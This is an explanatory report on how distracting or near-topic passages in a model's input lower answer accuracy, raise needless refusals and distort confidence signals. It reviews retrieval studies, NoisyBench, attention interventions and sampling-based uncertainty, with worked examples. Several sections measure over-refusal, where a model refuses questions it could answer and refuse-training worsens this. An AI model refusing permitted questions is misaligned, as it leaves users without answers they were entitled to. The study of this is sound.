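Real search results also looked worse than generated passages. Llama's ECE was above 0.4 with passages from either search method, compared with 0.258 with three near-topic passages written by Gemini. The comparison is rough because the prompts may have differed, but it suggests that passages from a search engine do more harm than those a model writes when told to avoid anything resembling an answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real retrieval errors may not fit neatly into their categories.

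### Lost answers and needless refusals

Zhou and colleagues took near-topic passages from a search engine. For each question, they combined keyword search with search by meaning, reranked the results, and kept high-ranking passages that did not contain the answer. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions in Chinese and a Llama model of similar size on questions in English, because each model knew more in that language. Any difference between the Chinese and English results may therefore come from the models.

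The researchers first estimated what each model knew by asking it every question without documents, both with random sampling and by always choosing the most probable token. They then sorted the questions into four groups, from "highly known" to "unknown". The model should answer questions in the two best-known groups, so refusing one of these counts as over-refusal. It may reasonably refuse the others. "Overall accuracy" is the share of outputs that are either right answers or proper refusals.

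With no passages, Qwen's overall accuracy was 0.427 and it never over-refused. With ten near-topic passages, its overall accuracy fell to 0.290 and its over-refusal rate rose to 0.355. The rates Zhou and colleagues publish are consistent with a test of 300 questions, 152 of which the model should have answered.

| Passages in the input | Right answers | Wrong answers | Refusals | Overall accuracy | Brier score |
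|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 172 | 8 | 0.427 | 0.245 |
| Ten near-topic | 32 | 159 | 109 | 0.290 | 0.325 |
| One gold, nine near-topic | 259 | 41 | 0 | 0.863 | 0.079 |

Overall accuracy fell from 0.427 to 0.290, but this understates the damage because the measure also gives credit for 55 proper refusals. Right answers alone fell by almost three-quarters, from 120 to 32.

On the 152 questions that Qwen should have answered, it got 119 right and 33 wrong without passages. With ten near-topic passages, it got 22 right and 76 wrong, and refused 54. Over-refusal accounts for a little more than half of the drop in right answers, and new wrong answers account for the rest.

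Nine near-topic passages did little harm when a tenth, the gold passage, contained the answer. Qwen's performance more than recovered, as it refused nothing and answered 259 of the 300 questions correctly, including 150 of the 152 it should have known. Doubling the amount of near-topic text did not change this. On the Chinese questions, the Brier score for sampling agreement was 0.075 with one gold passage among 20 and 0.078 with one among ten. Each question asks for a short fact that needs only one passage, so these results may not hold for questions that require combining several.

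The effect of passages on confidence varied with how well the model knew the answer. Without passages, sampling agreement was slightly too low on the highly known questions and too high on the rest. With only near-topic passages, the model became strongly overconfident, and its confidence was widely scattered in every group. With one gold passage, it was underconfident in every group except the unknown questions.

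### Training a model to refuse

Near-topic passages make models refuse too often, so Zhou and colleagues tested whether further training could correct this. One method, R-tuning, trains a model to answer "I don't know" to the questions it gets wrong without documents. The other methods include passages in the training examples. The table shows how each version of Qwen responded to ten near-topic passages, and the last column gives its overall accuracy with one gold passage among ten.

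| Further training | Right | Wrong | Refused | Brier score | Overall accuracy with gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 159 | 109 | 0.325 | 0.863 |
| R-tuning | 25 | 60 | 215 | 0.408 | 0.830 |
| Near-topic passages, refusing unknown questions | 100 | 73 | 127 | 0.216 | 0.787 |
| Gold passages, never refusing | 120 | 180 | 0 | 0.204 | 0.827 |
| Gold and near-topic passages, never refusing | 129 | 171 | 0 | 0.189 | 0.820 |

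R-tuning taught the model to refuse but not to ignore the passages, and it made over-refusal worse. The model refused 103 of the 152 questions it should have answered, compared with 54 without further training.

Training with near-topic passages was much better suited to the problem. The model recovered most of its lost answers and still refused 127 questions. However, when a gold passage was present, it also refused 69 of the 300 questions, and its overall accuracy dropped by almost 8 points.

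The two versions that never refused had the best Brier scores but also gave the most wrong answers, 180 and 171. Their good scores mean that the model was less confident in many of its wrong answers, which helps only if someone acts on the confidence. Zhou and colleagues conclude that better refusals don't necessarily bring better calibration. They also tested a rule that compares uncertainty with and without the passages before deciding whether to answer.

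### Signals that disagree

A study's findings about confidence depend largely on the signal used to measure it. Zhou and colleagues calculated Brier scores for nine signals, excluding refusals. The table shows five of these signals, and lower scores are better.

| Signal | English: none | English: ten near-topic | English: one gold, nine near-topic | Chinese: none | Chinese: ten near-topic | Chinese: one gold, nine near-topic |
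|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal, same turn as the answer | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 | 0.477 | 0.441 | 0.119 |
| Verbal, separate turn | 0.339 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.448 | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 |
| Entropy of the samples | 0.126 | 0.305 | 0.030 | 0.253 | 0.256 | 0.093 |
| Similarity of the samples | 0.200 | 0.229 | 0.292 | 0.236 | 0.277 | 0.297 |

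On the English questions, adding ten near-topic passages seems to have improved the calibration of verbal confidence and worsened that of sampling agreement. The entropy signal worsened most, from 0.126 to 0.305, which is a worse score than assigning 0.5 confidence to every answer would get. The similarity signal, which compares the wording of all the samples, scored worst when the gold passage was present, whereas agreement scored best then. A researcher using only one of these signals could have reported that near-topic passages help calibration, that they hurt it, or that gold passages hurt it.

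Even signals that use the same samples can give different confidence values. Zhou and colleagues drew 16 answers per question. Sampling agreement ignores how the less common answers are spread, but the entropy signal takes account of it:

entropy confidence = 1 − [−Σ pᵢ × log(pᵢ)] ÷ log(number of different answers)

where pᵢ is the share of samples that gave answer i. Suppose 10 of the 16 samples say 1809 and the other 6 all say 1811. Agreement is 0.63, but entropy confidence is only 0.05, because two answers at 63% and 38% are close to an even split. If the other 6 samples instead gave six different years, agreement would still be 0.63 and entropy confidence would rise to 0.31. Neither number is a probability of being right until somebody checks it against accuracy, and near-topic passages can change the spread of the wrong answers as well as their number.

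A stable Brier score can hide a large loss of calibration, because the score also depends on accuracy. On the Chinese questions, the Brier score for sampling agreement barely moved when the passages were added, from 0.250 to 0.261. If a share p of the answers is right, a signal that gives every answer the confidence p scores p × (1 − p). Excluding refusals, Qwen got 41% of its answers right without passages and 17% with ten near-topic ones, so this constant signal would score 0.24 and then 0.14. If both sets of results come from the same answers, sampling agreement was about as good as the constant signal without passages and much worse with them.

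Even apart from the effect of refusals, the apparent improvement in the verbal confidence score is also doubtful, because any signal that gives low values scores well when few answers are right. A score of 0.139 could mean that the model lowered its stated confidence because the passages were useless, which would be good, but it does not show that the model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

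Liu and colleagues compared signals on a test where some inputs had contradictory passages, some had one useful passage and some had none. The table gives average ECE, with AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Verbal confidence | P(True) | Sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 (0.605) | 0.479 (0.434) | 0.342 (0.660) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 (0.730) | 0.434 (0.564) | 0.414 (0.613) |
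| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 (0.657) | 0.464 (0.592) | 0.190 (0.710) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 (0.654) | 0.391 (0.574) | 0.170 (0.709) |

For the two DeepSeek models, agreement had less than half the expected calibration error (ECE) of verbal confidence. For Qwen2.5, verbal confidence did better on both measures. P(True), the model's judgment of its own answer, was the worst at ranking right answers above wrong ones on all four models, and for Llama it ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not.

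Retrieval may affect different confidence signals in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues cite work by Soudani and colleagues, who found that most signals based on internal probabilities or repeated samples had a higher expected calibration error with retrieval than without it. Verbal confidence had a lower error in the comparison of BM25 and Contriever. However, tests of seven models on *BLUFF-1000* gave early signs that the uncertainty in their wording did not match the quality of their sources. This benchmark gives models conflicting evidence to imitate poor retrieval.

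### Why two studies seem to contradict each other

Liu and colleagues found that models become overconfident when useless passages appear next to a gold one. Zhou and colleagues found that a model given one gold passage among nine useless ones is well calibrated and, if anything, underconfident. Both results can be true.

The studies use different baselines. Liu and colleagues compared a gold passage mixed with useless ones against the gold passage alone, which is the best input a model can get, so any change was likely to be for the worse. Zhou and colleagues compared the same kind of mixture with no passages at all, and the benefit of having the answer outweighed the harm from the nine other passages. Their calibration results do not include a gold passage alone, so the size of that harm can't be calculated from them.

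The studies also measure confidence differently. The overconfidence appears in verbal confidence, a percentage the model states once after step-by-step reasoning, while the underconfidence appears in agreement among 16 samples. A gold passage makes the samples converge on the right answer, but if near-topic text leads two or three of them to other answers, agreement drops to between 0.8 and 0.9 even though the majority answer is still right. A single stated percentage does not reflect this disagreement.

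Together, the two studies show three patterns. With a gold passage and irrelevant ones, verbal confidence is slightly higher than with the gold passage alone, and agreement stays high. With a gold passage and misleading ones, verbal confidence stays about the same while accuracy drops sharply. Without a gold passage, the model refuses more often, and when it does answer, its agreement varies widely and is too high for its accuracy. Only the last case has a visible warning, the refusals, but the model also refuses questions it could have answered.

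### Do random passages help?

Cuconasu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Power of Noise* that adding random passages to the input can improve a model's answers. If this held generally, people building search systems would do better to fill the input with unrelated text than with near-topic search results. Among later papers, Liu and colleagues list the work with studies showing that noise harms accuracy, while Zhou and colleagues cite it in support of a case where noise helped.

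In that case, near-topic passages raised the accuracy of answers to "weakly known" and "unknown" questions above their level without passages, and lowered it on "highly known" and "maybe known" ones. This is a benefit from near-topic passages, not random ones, so it is only indirect support for Cuconasu and colleagues. It has at least three possible explanations:

- A near-topic passage may narrow the guesses. Somebody who has no idea when Lincoln was born will do better after reading that his eldest son was born in 1843.
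- A model that nearly always gets a question wrong has almost nothing to lose, so any change in its answers can only help. The reverse holds for questions that it nearly always gets right.
- Sorting questions by past answers creates a small gain by itself. A question with a 5% chance of a right answer has a 44% chance of producing none in 16 samples and so looking unknown. Asking it again will sometimes produce a right answer, with or without passages.

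The second explanation also fits the experiments by Wang and colleagues with unrelated Wikipedia text and by Zhang and colleagues with pseudo-words. In both, average accuracy sometimes barely moved even though many answers changed. If this explanation is right, the average effect of random text depends on how many of the test questions the model can already answer, with more room for gains when it can answer few and more room for losses when it can answer most.

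The evidence on confidence is less favorable to random passages. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, adding off-topic passages to the gold one worsened both ECE and AUROC for both models. Even where random text improves accuracy, the gain would not make up for confidence values that separate right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance.

The harm from near-topic passages seems to depend on whether they contain something that could pass for an answer. The mild passages from Gemini did not, and they did no more damage than off-topic text. Qwen lost most of its right answers when its context held nothing better than the search-engine passages that Zhou and colleagues chose for their closeness to the question. In the film example from Amiraz and colleagues, a passage that named a wrong answer was enough to override even the gold passage. A search engine favors passages with the right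 names, dates and kinds of fact, which also make a wrong answer look plausible.

### How often search has to find the answer

The counts for Qwen allow a rough estimate of when search is worth using. Let g be the share of questions for which the search finds a gold passage, and suppose that all the other passages are near-topic. The expected number of right answers out of 300 is

259 × g + 32 × (1 − g)

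Without any passages, the model gets 120 right. Search does better when g is above 0.39, which a reasonable search engine should manage. For the 152 questions that the model should know, the calculation is less favorable. There the model gets 119 right without passages, 150 with a gold passage and 22 with only near-topic ones:

150 × g + 22 × (1 − g) > 119, so g > 0.76

On questions the model can already answer, search needs to succeed about three times in four to avoid doing more harm than good. These numbers come from one small model, and Zhou and colleagues deliberately chose difficult near-topic passages, so ordinary search results may be less harmful.

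Suppose the search succeeds 80% of the time. The model then answers about 278 of the 300 questions and gets about 214 right, or 77%. Its answers are right 86% of the time with a gold passage and 17% of the time without one. If the model were equally confident in both cases, Lucy could not tell which answers came from a failed search. At $30 for each late payment, each answer from a failed search that she accepted would cost her about $25 on average.

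## How a distractor changes the reasoning that leads to the answer

Before answering, the model processes the distractor's tokens along with the question. It may also write one of the distractor's numbers into its working and build later steps on it. Lucy sees only the final answer, so an answer that a distractor made wrong looks to her like any other.

To study how a distractor changes a model's reasoning, some researchers record the model's attention or its written reasoning and compare right answers with wrong ones. This can show that a pattern correlates with errors, but not that it causes them. Showing a cause takes an intervention, so other researchers change one part of the process, run the model again and check whether the answer changes.

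### Attention to the distractor's tokens

A language model processes its input in layers. Within each layer, every token has a vector that represents its meaning so far, and a mechanism called attention updates this vector with information from earlier tokens. Attention gives each of those tokens a score s and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(sⱼ)

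Because the weights must add up to 1, every added token reduces the weight on the others. Suppose the values of exp(s) for the tokens of Lucy's original problem add up to 9, and the values for the rent sentence add up to 3. The original tokens then have 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, of the weight instead of all of it. A model can learn to give irrelevant tokens very low scores, but exp(s) is never exactly zero.

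*Lost in the Noise* measured attention to distractors in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, using counting questions from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). A typical question states that you have a cat and a dog, adds the probability that the animals have certain weights, and asks how many animals you have. The model attended far more to the distractor's tokens when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is only a correlation, and the extra attention could be a result of the mistake, because a model that has already started calculating with the animals' weights will attend to them as it writes.

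In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) changed attention weights directly, mainly in Gemma-2-9b-it, a small open model from Google. One prompt says that the speaker is holding a fishing rod and sees a bank, and asks whether the bank is a geographical feature. A second version asks whether it is a financial institution, and the model had to get both right. Placing up to five random Wikipedia sentences around the clue sharply reduced accuracy on these questions and on two other sets, about renamed capital cities and the gender of people in various professions.

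Lepori and colleagues attribute the errors to timing. For example, the vector for "bank" has to incorporate the mention of a fishing rod before the question's tokens use that vector, but both processes run in parallel through the layers. If the question's tokens use the vector too early, they get the financial sense of the word.

Some of their evidence is correlational. Attention from the question to the key word peaked in the middle layers, and the model's internal preference for "yes" or "no" became clear at around layer 20, about halfway through. Their interventions provide stronger evidence:

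- They set the attention weights on the distractor sentences to zero in five layers at a time. This raised accuracy in the early layers and made no difference in the second half of the model. Doing the same to the clue lowered accuracy in the early layers.
- They copied the vector for the key word from a run without distractors into a run with them, and accuracy rose.
- They copied the vector from a later layer into an earlier layer of the same run. Accuracy rose again, which suggests that the model had worked out the right meaning too late to use it.

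The copying experiments tested many layers per question and counted a success if any of them worked, so the gains are larger than a practical fix would achieve. Random changes to the vector helped much less, even with many tries. The experiments show that distractors can cause errors by delaying the interpretation of a key word, but they do not show that the same delay makes a model subtract Lucy's mother's rent in a problem where every word has a clear meaning.

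### How unrelated text shifts the answer scores

Attention may also explain the straight-line rule that Wang and colleagues found for the margin between "yes" and "no" in models that answer questions about images. Suppose that the original input keeps a share λ of the attention after someone adds unrelated text, and that the margin depends on the attention output in a roughly linear way. Then

margin with text ≈ λ × margin without text + (1 − λ) × margin from the added text alone

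This has the same form as their fitted line, a × margin + b, with a = λ and b = (1 − λ) × margin from the added text. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on the object benchmark POPE, a = 0.55 and b = −1.05, so the added text would have a margin of −1.05 ÷ 0.45 = −2.33, which is a "no" with a probability of 0.91. The fitted line moves every answer's margin toward that value.

| Answer without the text | Answer with the text |
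|---|---|
| Yes, 0.95 | Yes, 0.65 |
| Yes, 0.73 | No, 0.62 |
| No, 0.73 | No, 0.83 |
| No, 0.95 | No, 0.94 |

The third row matters most for calibration because unrelated text makes a hesitant "no" more confident, although it provides no evidence about the image. If the right answer is "yes", the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

The attention account fits only partly. An introductory line saying that the text was possibly related to the image lowered the slope a, as expected if the model attended more to the text. But a lower λ should also make b more negative, and b hardly changed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not have a complete causal explanation, though their paired runs do show that the text changes the margins. Among the different texts they tested, a was highest when the text supported the right answer, lower when it was unrelated, and lowest when it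 contradicted the right answer.

To undo the effect, they fitted a and b on one part of a benchmark and applied the reverse calculation to the rest:

corrected margin = (margin with text − b) ÷ a

The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Measure | POPE | AMBER | MME | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without text | 86.1% | 82.7% | 78.7% | 73.2% |
| Accuracy with text | 78.0% | 74.9% | 68.5% | 69.2% |
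| Accuracy after correction | 84.6% | 79.7% | 76.5% | 72.3% |
| Answers changed by the text | 16.6% | 29.2% | 30.2% | 36.3% |
| Answers still changed after correction | 6.1% | 13.6% | 12.6% | 14.8% |

Values fitted on POPE worked nearly as well on the other three benchmarks, which suggests they reflect the model more than the benchmark. But the size of the effect depends on the setup. In the paper's main comparison, the same model changed only 2.3% of its POPE answers.

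The corrected margin is positive whenever the margin with text is above b, so the gain in accuracy comes entirely from moving the cutoff between "yes" and "no". Dividing by a changes only the confidence, much as temperature scaling does. The accuracy figures don't test whether this division restores calibration. The correction also requires knowing that the text is irrelevant. Applying it to a useful passage would remove some of the passage's benefit.

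### NoisyBench

The models in these experiments gave short answers to yes-or-no questions. *Lost in the Noise* tested seven reasoning models on NoisyBench, a collection of 2,766 questions from 11 datasets. The datasets cover retrieval, reasoning, tool use and "alignment", which here means social bias and statements about the model's own survival and self-awareness.

Each model answered under four conditions: no distractor, random documents, random chat histories from real chatbot users, and near-topic text ("hard negatives"). The retrieval datasets already contained near-topic passages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the near-topic text for the other tasks. On nearly every task, most distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens.

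| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat | Near-topic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

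These figures are harmonic means of the 11 scores:

harmonic mean = 11 ÷ (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₁)

One low score pulls a harmonic mean down much further than an ordinary mean. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary mean falls from 80.2 without distractors to 57.0 with near-topic text, a loss of 29%, compared with 38% for the harmonic mean. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose ordinary mean falls 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. The gap between those two drops is mostly due to a score of 0.8 on one tool-use test, which makes up 72% of the sum of reciprocals in the harmonic mean's denominator.

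Most of the tests use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, rather than plain accuracy. Where the original benchmark did not define k, it is set to 8. With k at 8, a question that the model gets right 30% of the time passes 94% of the time. If a distractor cut the chance of a right answer from 90% to 30%, the score would barely change, but Lucy gets only one answer and would notice a large difference. The tool-use tests instead require every attempt to succeed.

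The text of the paper also wrongly attributes some drops in score to random distractors. It reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0 to 60.5 on BBQ, a test of social bias, and that DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93.0 to 33.7. In the results table, both lower scores are in the near-topic rows, and the scores with random documents are 90.0 and 87.0. Random documents did lower some other alignment scores, such as GPT-OSS 120B's score on the survival questions, which fell from 84.7 to 49.5.

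The near-topic text for BBQ may have been misleading rather than merely irrelevant. One printed reasoning trace contains a reference to an instruction that each document argues for one particular option. If the documents did that, the large drops on BBQ are weak evidence about the effect of harmless text.

Larger models were more robust, up to a point. Within the Qwen3 family, the biggest improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models performed almost identically. Mixing all three kinds of distractor hurt performance more than any one kind did, even though the total length stayed the same.

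### From the input into the working

The printed traces from NoisyBench show two ways a distractor can spoil the reasoning. In one BBQ question, Noor and Miguel refuse to sign a permission slip, and the model is asked who strictly obeys their husband. The right answer is that nobody can tell. When the input included text on a related topic, the model noted that a story described Noor accepting her husband's view and used this as evidence about her.

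Another question mentions a lawyer and a bartender and asks who did very well in high school. Without a distractor, the model correctly concluded that it couldn't answer. With random documents added, it assumed that one of the two had to be right and chose the lawyer because of a stereotype. The printed reasoning doesn't mention anything from the documents, so searching it for the distractor's content would miss this error, as it would miss some of the wrong answers to Maria's soap problem.

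Once the model writes a mistaken step, that step becomes part of the input for every later token. After the model has included the rent in Lucy's sum, 66 is the correct result of that sum, and the model catches the error only if it rechecks the earlier step.

Two studies of models that reason about images support this account. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) added true but irrelevant details to 506 images, checked that the correct answers stayed the same, and compared models trained for long reasoning with their base models. Qwen2.5-VL lost 6.3 percentage points of accuracy, while its five reasoning versions lost between 8.1 and 12.8. Qwen3-VL lost 1.2 points without the reasoning training and 4.0 with it.

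The reasoning versions held up about as well as their base models on blurred or otherwise degraded images, so weaker visual perception doesn't explain the gap. The wrong answers often used the added details as evidence, but this observation is correlational. The smallest gap, 1.8 points, is only nine images. Five of the six comparisons also share one base model, so they are not independent.

Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, counted the visual features mentioned in each reasoning trace and found that accuracy was lower when a larger share of them belonged to distractors. They also ran experiments that blocked attention, and the results suggest that the features written in the trace directly affect the answer. These experiments come closer than the correlation to causal evidence that later steps rely on earlier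 ones.

### Longer reasoning

Gema and colleagues tested whether reasoning for longer helps a model notice that a detail like the rent is irrelevant. Their questions needed almost no reasoning. A prompt might begin "You have an apple and an orange", continue with one to five distractors, and then ask how many fruits you have. The distractors were either statements about probabilities or pieces of Python code, and the correct answer was always 2.

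The study varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. The first was to set a reasoning budget, from none to several thousand tokens. This is an intervention, though the models followed the budgets only loosely. The second was to draw five answers to each question without a budget and sort them by length. This gives only a correlation, because an answer may be long because the model got stuck on the distractor.

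With the probability statements, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. This happened both when Gema and colleagues set the reasoning budget and when they sorted the answers by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell much further with five distractors, from 70% to 30%, but only when they sorted its answers by length, so the evidence for the largest effect in the experiment is of the weaker kind. OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

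The pattern was different with the Python distractors, where Claude Opus 4's accuracy dropped to about 80% with a larger reasoning budget, while o3's started lower and improved. On older math benchmarks, including GSM-IC, longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy.

A toy calculation shows how more reasoning can help in one case and hurt in another. Suppose that at each step a model with the right approach has a 5% chance of bringing in the distractor, and that a model already using the distractor has a 10% chance of dropping it. If the model starts with the right approach, the chance that it is using the distractor after n steps is

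⅓ × (1 − 0.85ⁿ)

The chance of being wrong is 5% after one step, 19% after five and 32% after twenty, and it eventually settles at one third whatever the starting point. More reasoning therefore hurts a model that starts out nearly always right and helps one that starts out wrong more than a third of the time. Real steps are not independent, but the traces that Gema and colleagues read show a similar pattern. The models were drawn to the distractor, considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractor.

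Familiar wording can have a similar effect. One question gives the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models often recognized the Birthday Paradox, a well-known probability puzzle, and tried to solve that instead. For o3, adding more distractors raised accuracy, probably because they made the puzzle harder to recognize.

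Gema and colleagues found the same drift when models predicted students' grades from real data on study hours, sleep, stress and other factors. Study hours had by far the strongest correlation with grades, at 0.73. But as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this.

*Lost in the Noise* repeated the method of sorting five answers by length. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on some tests and more accurate on others, but with near-topic distractors they were less accurate on every test. As distractors became more similar to the question, the models wrote more and their accuracy fell. Distractor length doesn't explain the extra reasoning, because longer distractors went with slightly shorter outputs.

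Distractors can also do harm without lengthening the reasoning. In tests by Bae and colleagues, irrelevant sentences in the question made the reasoning longer, but irrelevant objects in an image lowered accuracy and left the reasoning about as long as before. The length of the reasoning is therefore not a reliable sign of whether a distractor has misled the model.

### Agents with tools

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps and can call tools. In NoisyBench, the agents had tools such as a search function and a calculator. They scored higher than the same models without tools when there were no distractors, but lower in all three conditions with distractors.

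The paper offers several explanations. An agent may trust whatever a tool returns. A partial conclusion based on a distractor also becomes input for the next step of the agent's plan, and may lead it to search again and add more irrelevant text. These explanations are plausible, but comparing agents with plain models can't show which is right. To distinguish them, a researcher could remove the mistaken conclusion from the agent's notes after the first step and check whether the final answer is then correct.

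### Uncertainty as distractors accumulate

If distractors never changed a model's confidence, adding more of them would leave its uncertainty the same. The rise that *Lost in the Noise* found with up to ten near-topic distractors was in token entropy, which is low when one token is almost certain and high when several are about equally likely:

token entropy = −Σ p × log(p)

The entropy at each position is a sum over the ten most likely tokens. A choice between two tokens at 50% each has an entropy of 0.69, and one between 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.06. The score for each answer came from its ten highest token entropies.

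This is good evidence that distractors can change a model's confidence. It is also compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that average verbal confidence barely moved when they added misleading passages, because a model can use hesitant wording and still state 80% confidence at the end.

Some of the increase may come from length alone. Suppose 1% of tokens are 50–50 choices and the rest are nearly certain. A 200-token answer contains about two such choices, so its ten highest entropies average about 0.14. A 2,000-token answer contains about twenty, so the average is 0.69, even though the same share of its tokens are uncertain. Near-topic distractors make models write more, so they could raise the score in this way if it covers the reasoning as well as the final answer.

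A program that measures confidence only at the final number can miss uncertainty earlier in the reasoning. In Lucy's problem, the model might be uncertain about subtracting the 10 but not about the 66 that follows.

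## Why agreement between samples misses errors caused by a distractor

Sampling methods can miss errors caused by a distractor because every sample is generated from the same input. These methods treat agreement between answers as a sign that the answer is right, because a model that is uncertain about subtracting the rent should answer Lucy's question with $76 in some samples and $66 in others. But if the sentence about the rent leads most samples to subtract it, they agree on the wrong answer.

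### Two ways to combine samples

Self-consistency has three steps:

1. Give the model the same input n times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and let it reason to an answer each time.
2. Discard the reasoning and keep the final answers.
3. Return the most common answer.

If aᵢ is the answer from sample i, and [aᵢ = a] is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise, then

returned answer = the a with the largest Σ [aᵢ = a]

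Shi and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the model favor its most probable tokens somewhat more than it would at a temperature of 1, and broke ties between answers at random. Choosing the most common answer helps when several lines of reasoning lead to the right answer and mistakes lead to many different wrong ones.

Counting identical answers works for numbers but not for sentences, which can express one meaning in many ways. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced, counts meanings instead:

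1. Sample M answers to the same input.
2. Put two answers in one group if each entails the other, which means that if either is true, the other must be true as well.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and calculate the entropy of the groups.

p(group) = Σ p(answer), over the answers in the group

semantic entropy = −Σ p(group) × log p(group)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The result is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and log K when K meanings are equally likely.

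Suppose we ask a model for the capital of France, and it answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the first two answers mean the same thing, so they form one group with probability 0.9 and the entropy drops to 0.33.

A small model trained to judge entailment groups the answers. It reads each answer together with the question, because "Paris" alone isn't a claim. Kuhn and colleagues checked it against 300 answers they had labeled by hand, and it was right 92.7% of the time on one test and 95.5% on another. It compares a new answer with only one member of each existing group, which reduces computation.

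The estimate that Kuhn and colleagues print could mislead anyone who implements the method, because it averages −log p(group) over the groups. If each group counts once, a nine-to-one split scores 1.20 and an even split scores 0.69, so the more divided answers get the lower score. Kuhn and colleagues probably intended to average over the samples, which gives 0.33 and 0.69.

### Ten answers to the apples problem

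In the apples problem, Elsa's 5 apples and Anna's 7 make 12, and adding Liz's 4 peaches gives 16. The table gives invented counts for ten samples without the sentence about the peaches and ten with it. Each group's probability is its share of the samples.

| | Without the peaches | With the peaches |
|---|---|---|
| Samples that answer 12 (right) | 7 | 1 |
| Samples that answer 10 (ignoring Anna's extra 2) | 3 | 0 |
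| Samples that answer 16 (adding the peaches) | 0 | 9 |
| Majority answer | 12 | 16 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.33 |

The distractor makes the answer wrong and the model look more certain, so someone using Lucy's threshold of 0.9 would check the right answer and accept the wrong one.

Both methods correctly measure the model's tendency to answer 16 when the input includes the peaches. Drawing more samples measures that tendency more precisely but cannot correct it.

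More samples can even make the result worse. Suppose each sample is right 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. A single sample is right 40% of the time. A vote over 21 samples is right only when at least 11 of them are:

P(vote is right) = Σ C(21, k) × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6²¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 11 to 21

This comes to 17%, and with 101 samples it falls to about 2%. Voting makes the most common answer more likely to be selected, so it improves accuracy when that answer is right and reduces accuracy when a single wrong answer is the most common.

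### Disagreement between contexts

Comparing the two columns of the table reveals the problem that each column hides. Suppose a program draws half of its samples without the sentence about the peaches and half with it. The combined probabilities are 0.40 for 12, 0.15 for 10 and 0.45 for 16, with an entropy of 1.01. This total splits into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy within each context + disagreement between contexts

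1.01 = 0.47 + 0.54

The 0.47 is the average of 0.61 and 0.33. The remaining 0.54 is the mutual information between the context and the answer, which measures how much you learn about the answer by knowing which context the model read. For two equally weighted contexts it can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, so at 0.54 the two sets of answers disagree almost completely.

Ordinary sampling measures only the entropy within the context the model is given. With the peaches in the input, that entropy is 0.33. Drawing more samples from this input gives no information about the 0.54.

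Kuhn and colleagues mention mutual information as a measure of the uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. They left it out because it is hard to estimate for very large models and they wanted a method that works on existing models without changes. Used that way, mutual information measures disagreement between different versions of a model. The same calculation can measure disagreement between one model's answers when it reads different contexts.

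Methods that deliberately vary the context can measure how much the answers disagree, but a large disagreement does not show which context misled the model. A model might answer 1811 when asked for Lincoln's birth year, then 1809 when the gold passage is added. This disagreement is as large as one caused by a distractor, but here the added text corrected the answer.

### What voting achieved on GSM-IC

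The best evidence for sampling comes from GSM-IC. The table compares single answers from code-davinci-002 with the vote Shi and colleagues took over 20 samples.

| Prompting method | Base problems: single | Base problems: vote | With distractor: single | With distractor: vote | Macro: single | Macro: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0% | 96.0% | 72.4% | 88.1% | 6% | 30% |
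| Least-to-most | 94.0% | 99.0% | 77.5% | 93.4% | 18% | 45% |
| Program | 83.0% | 91.0% | 54.4% | 74.6% | 5% | 13% |
| Zero-shot | 44.0% | 76.0% | 29.0% | 64.3% | 1% | 1% |

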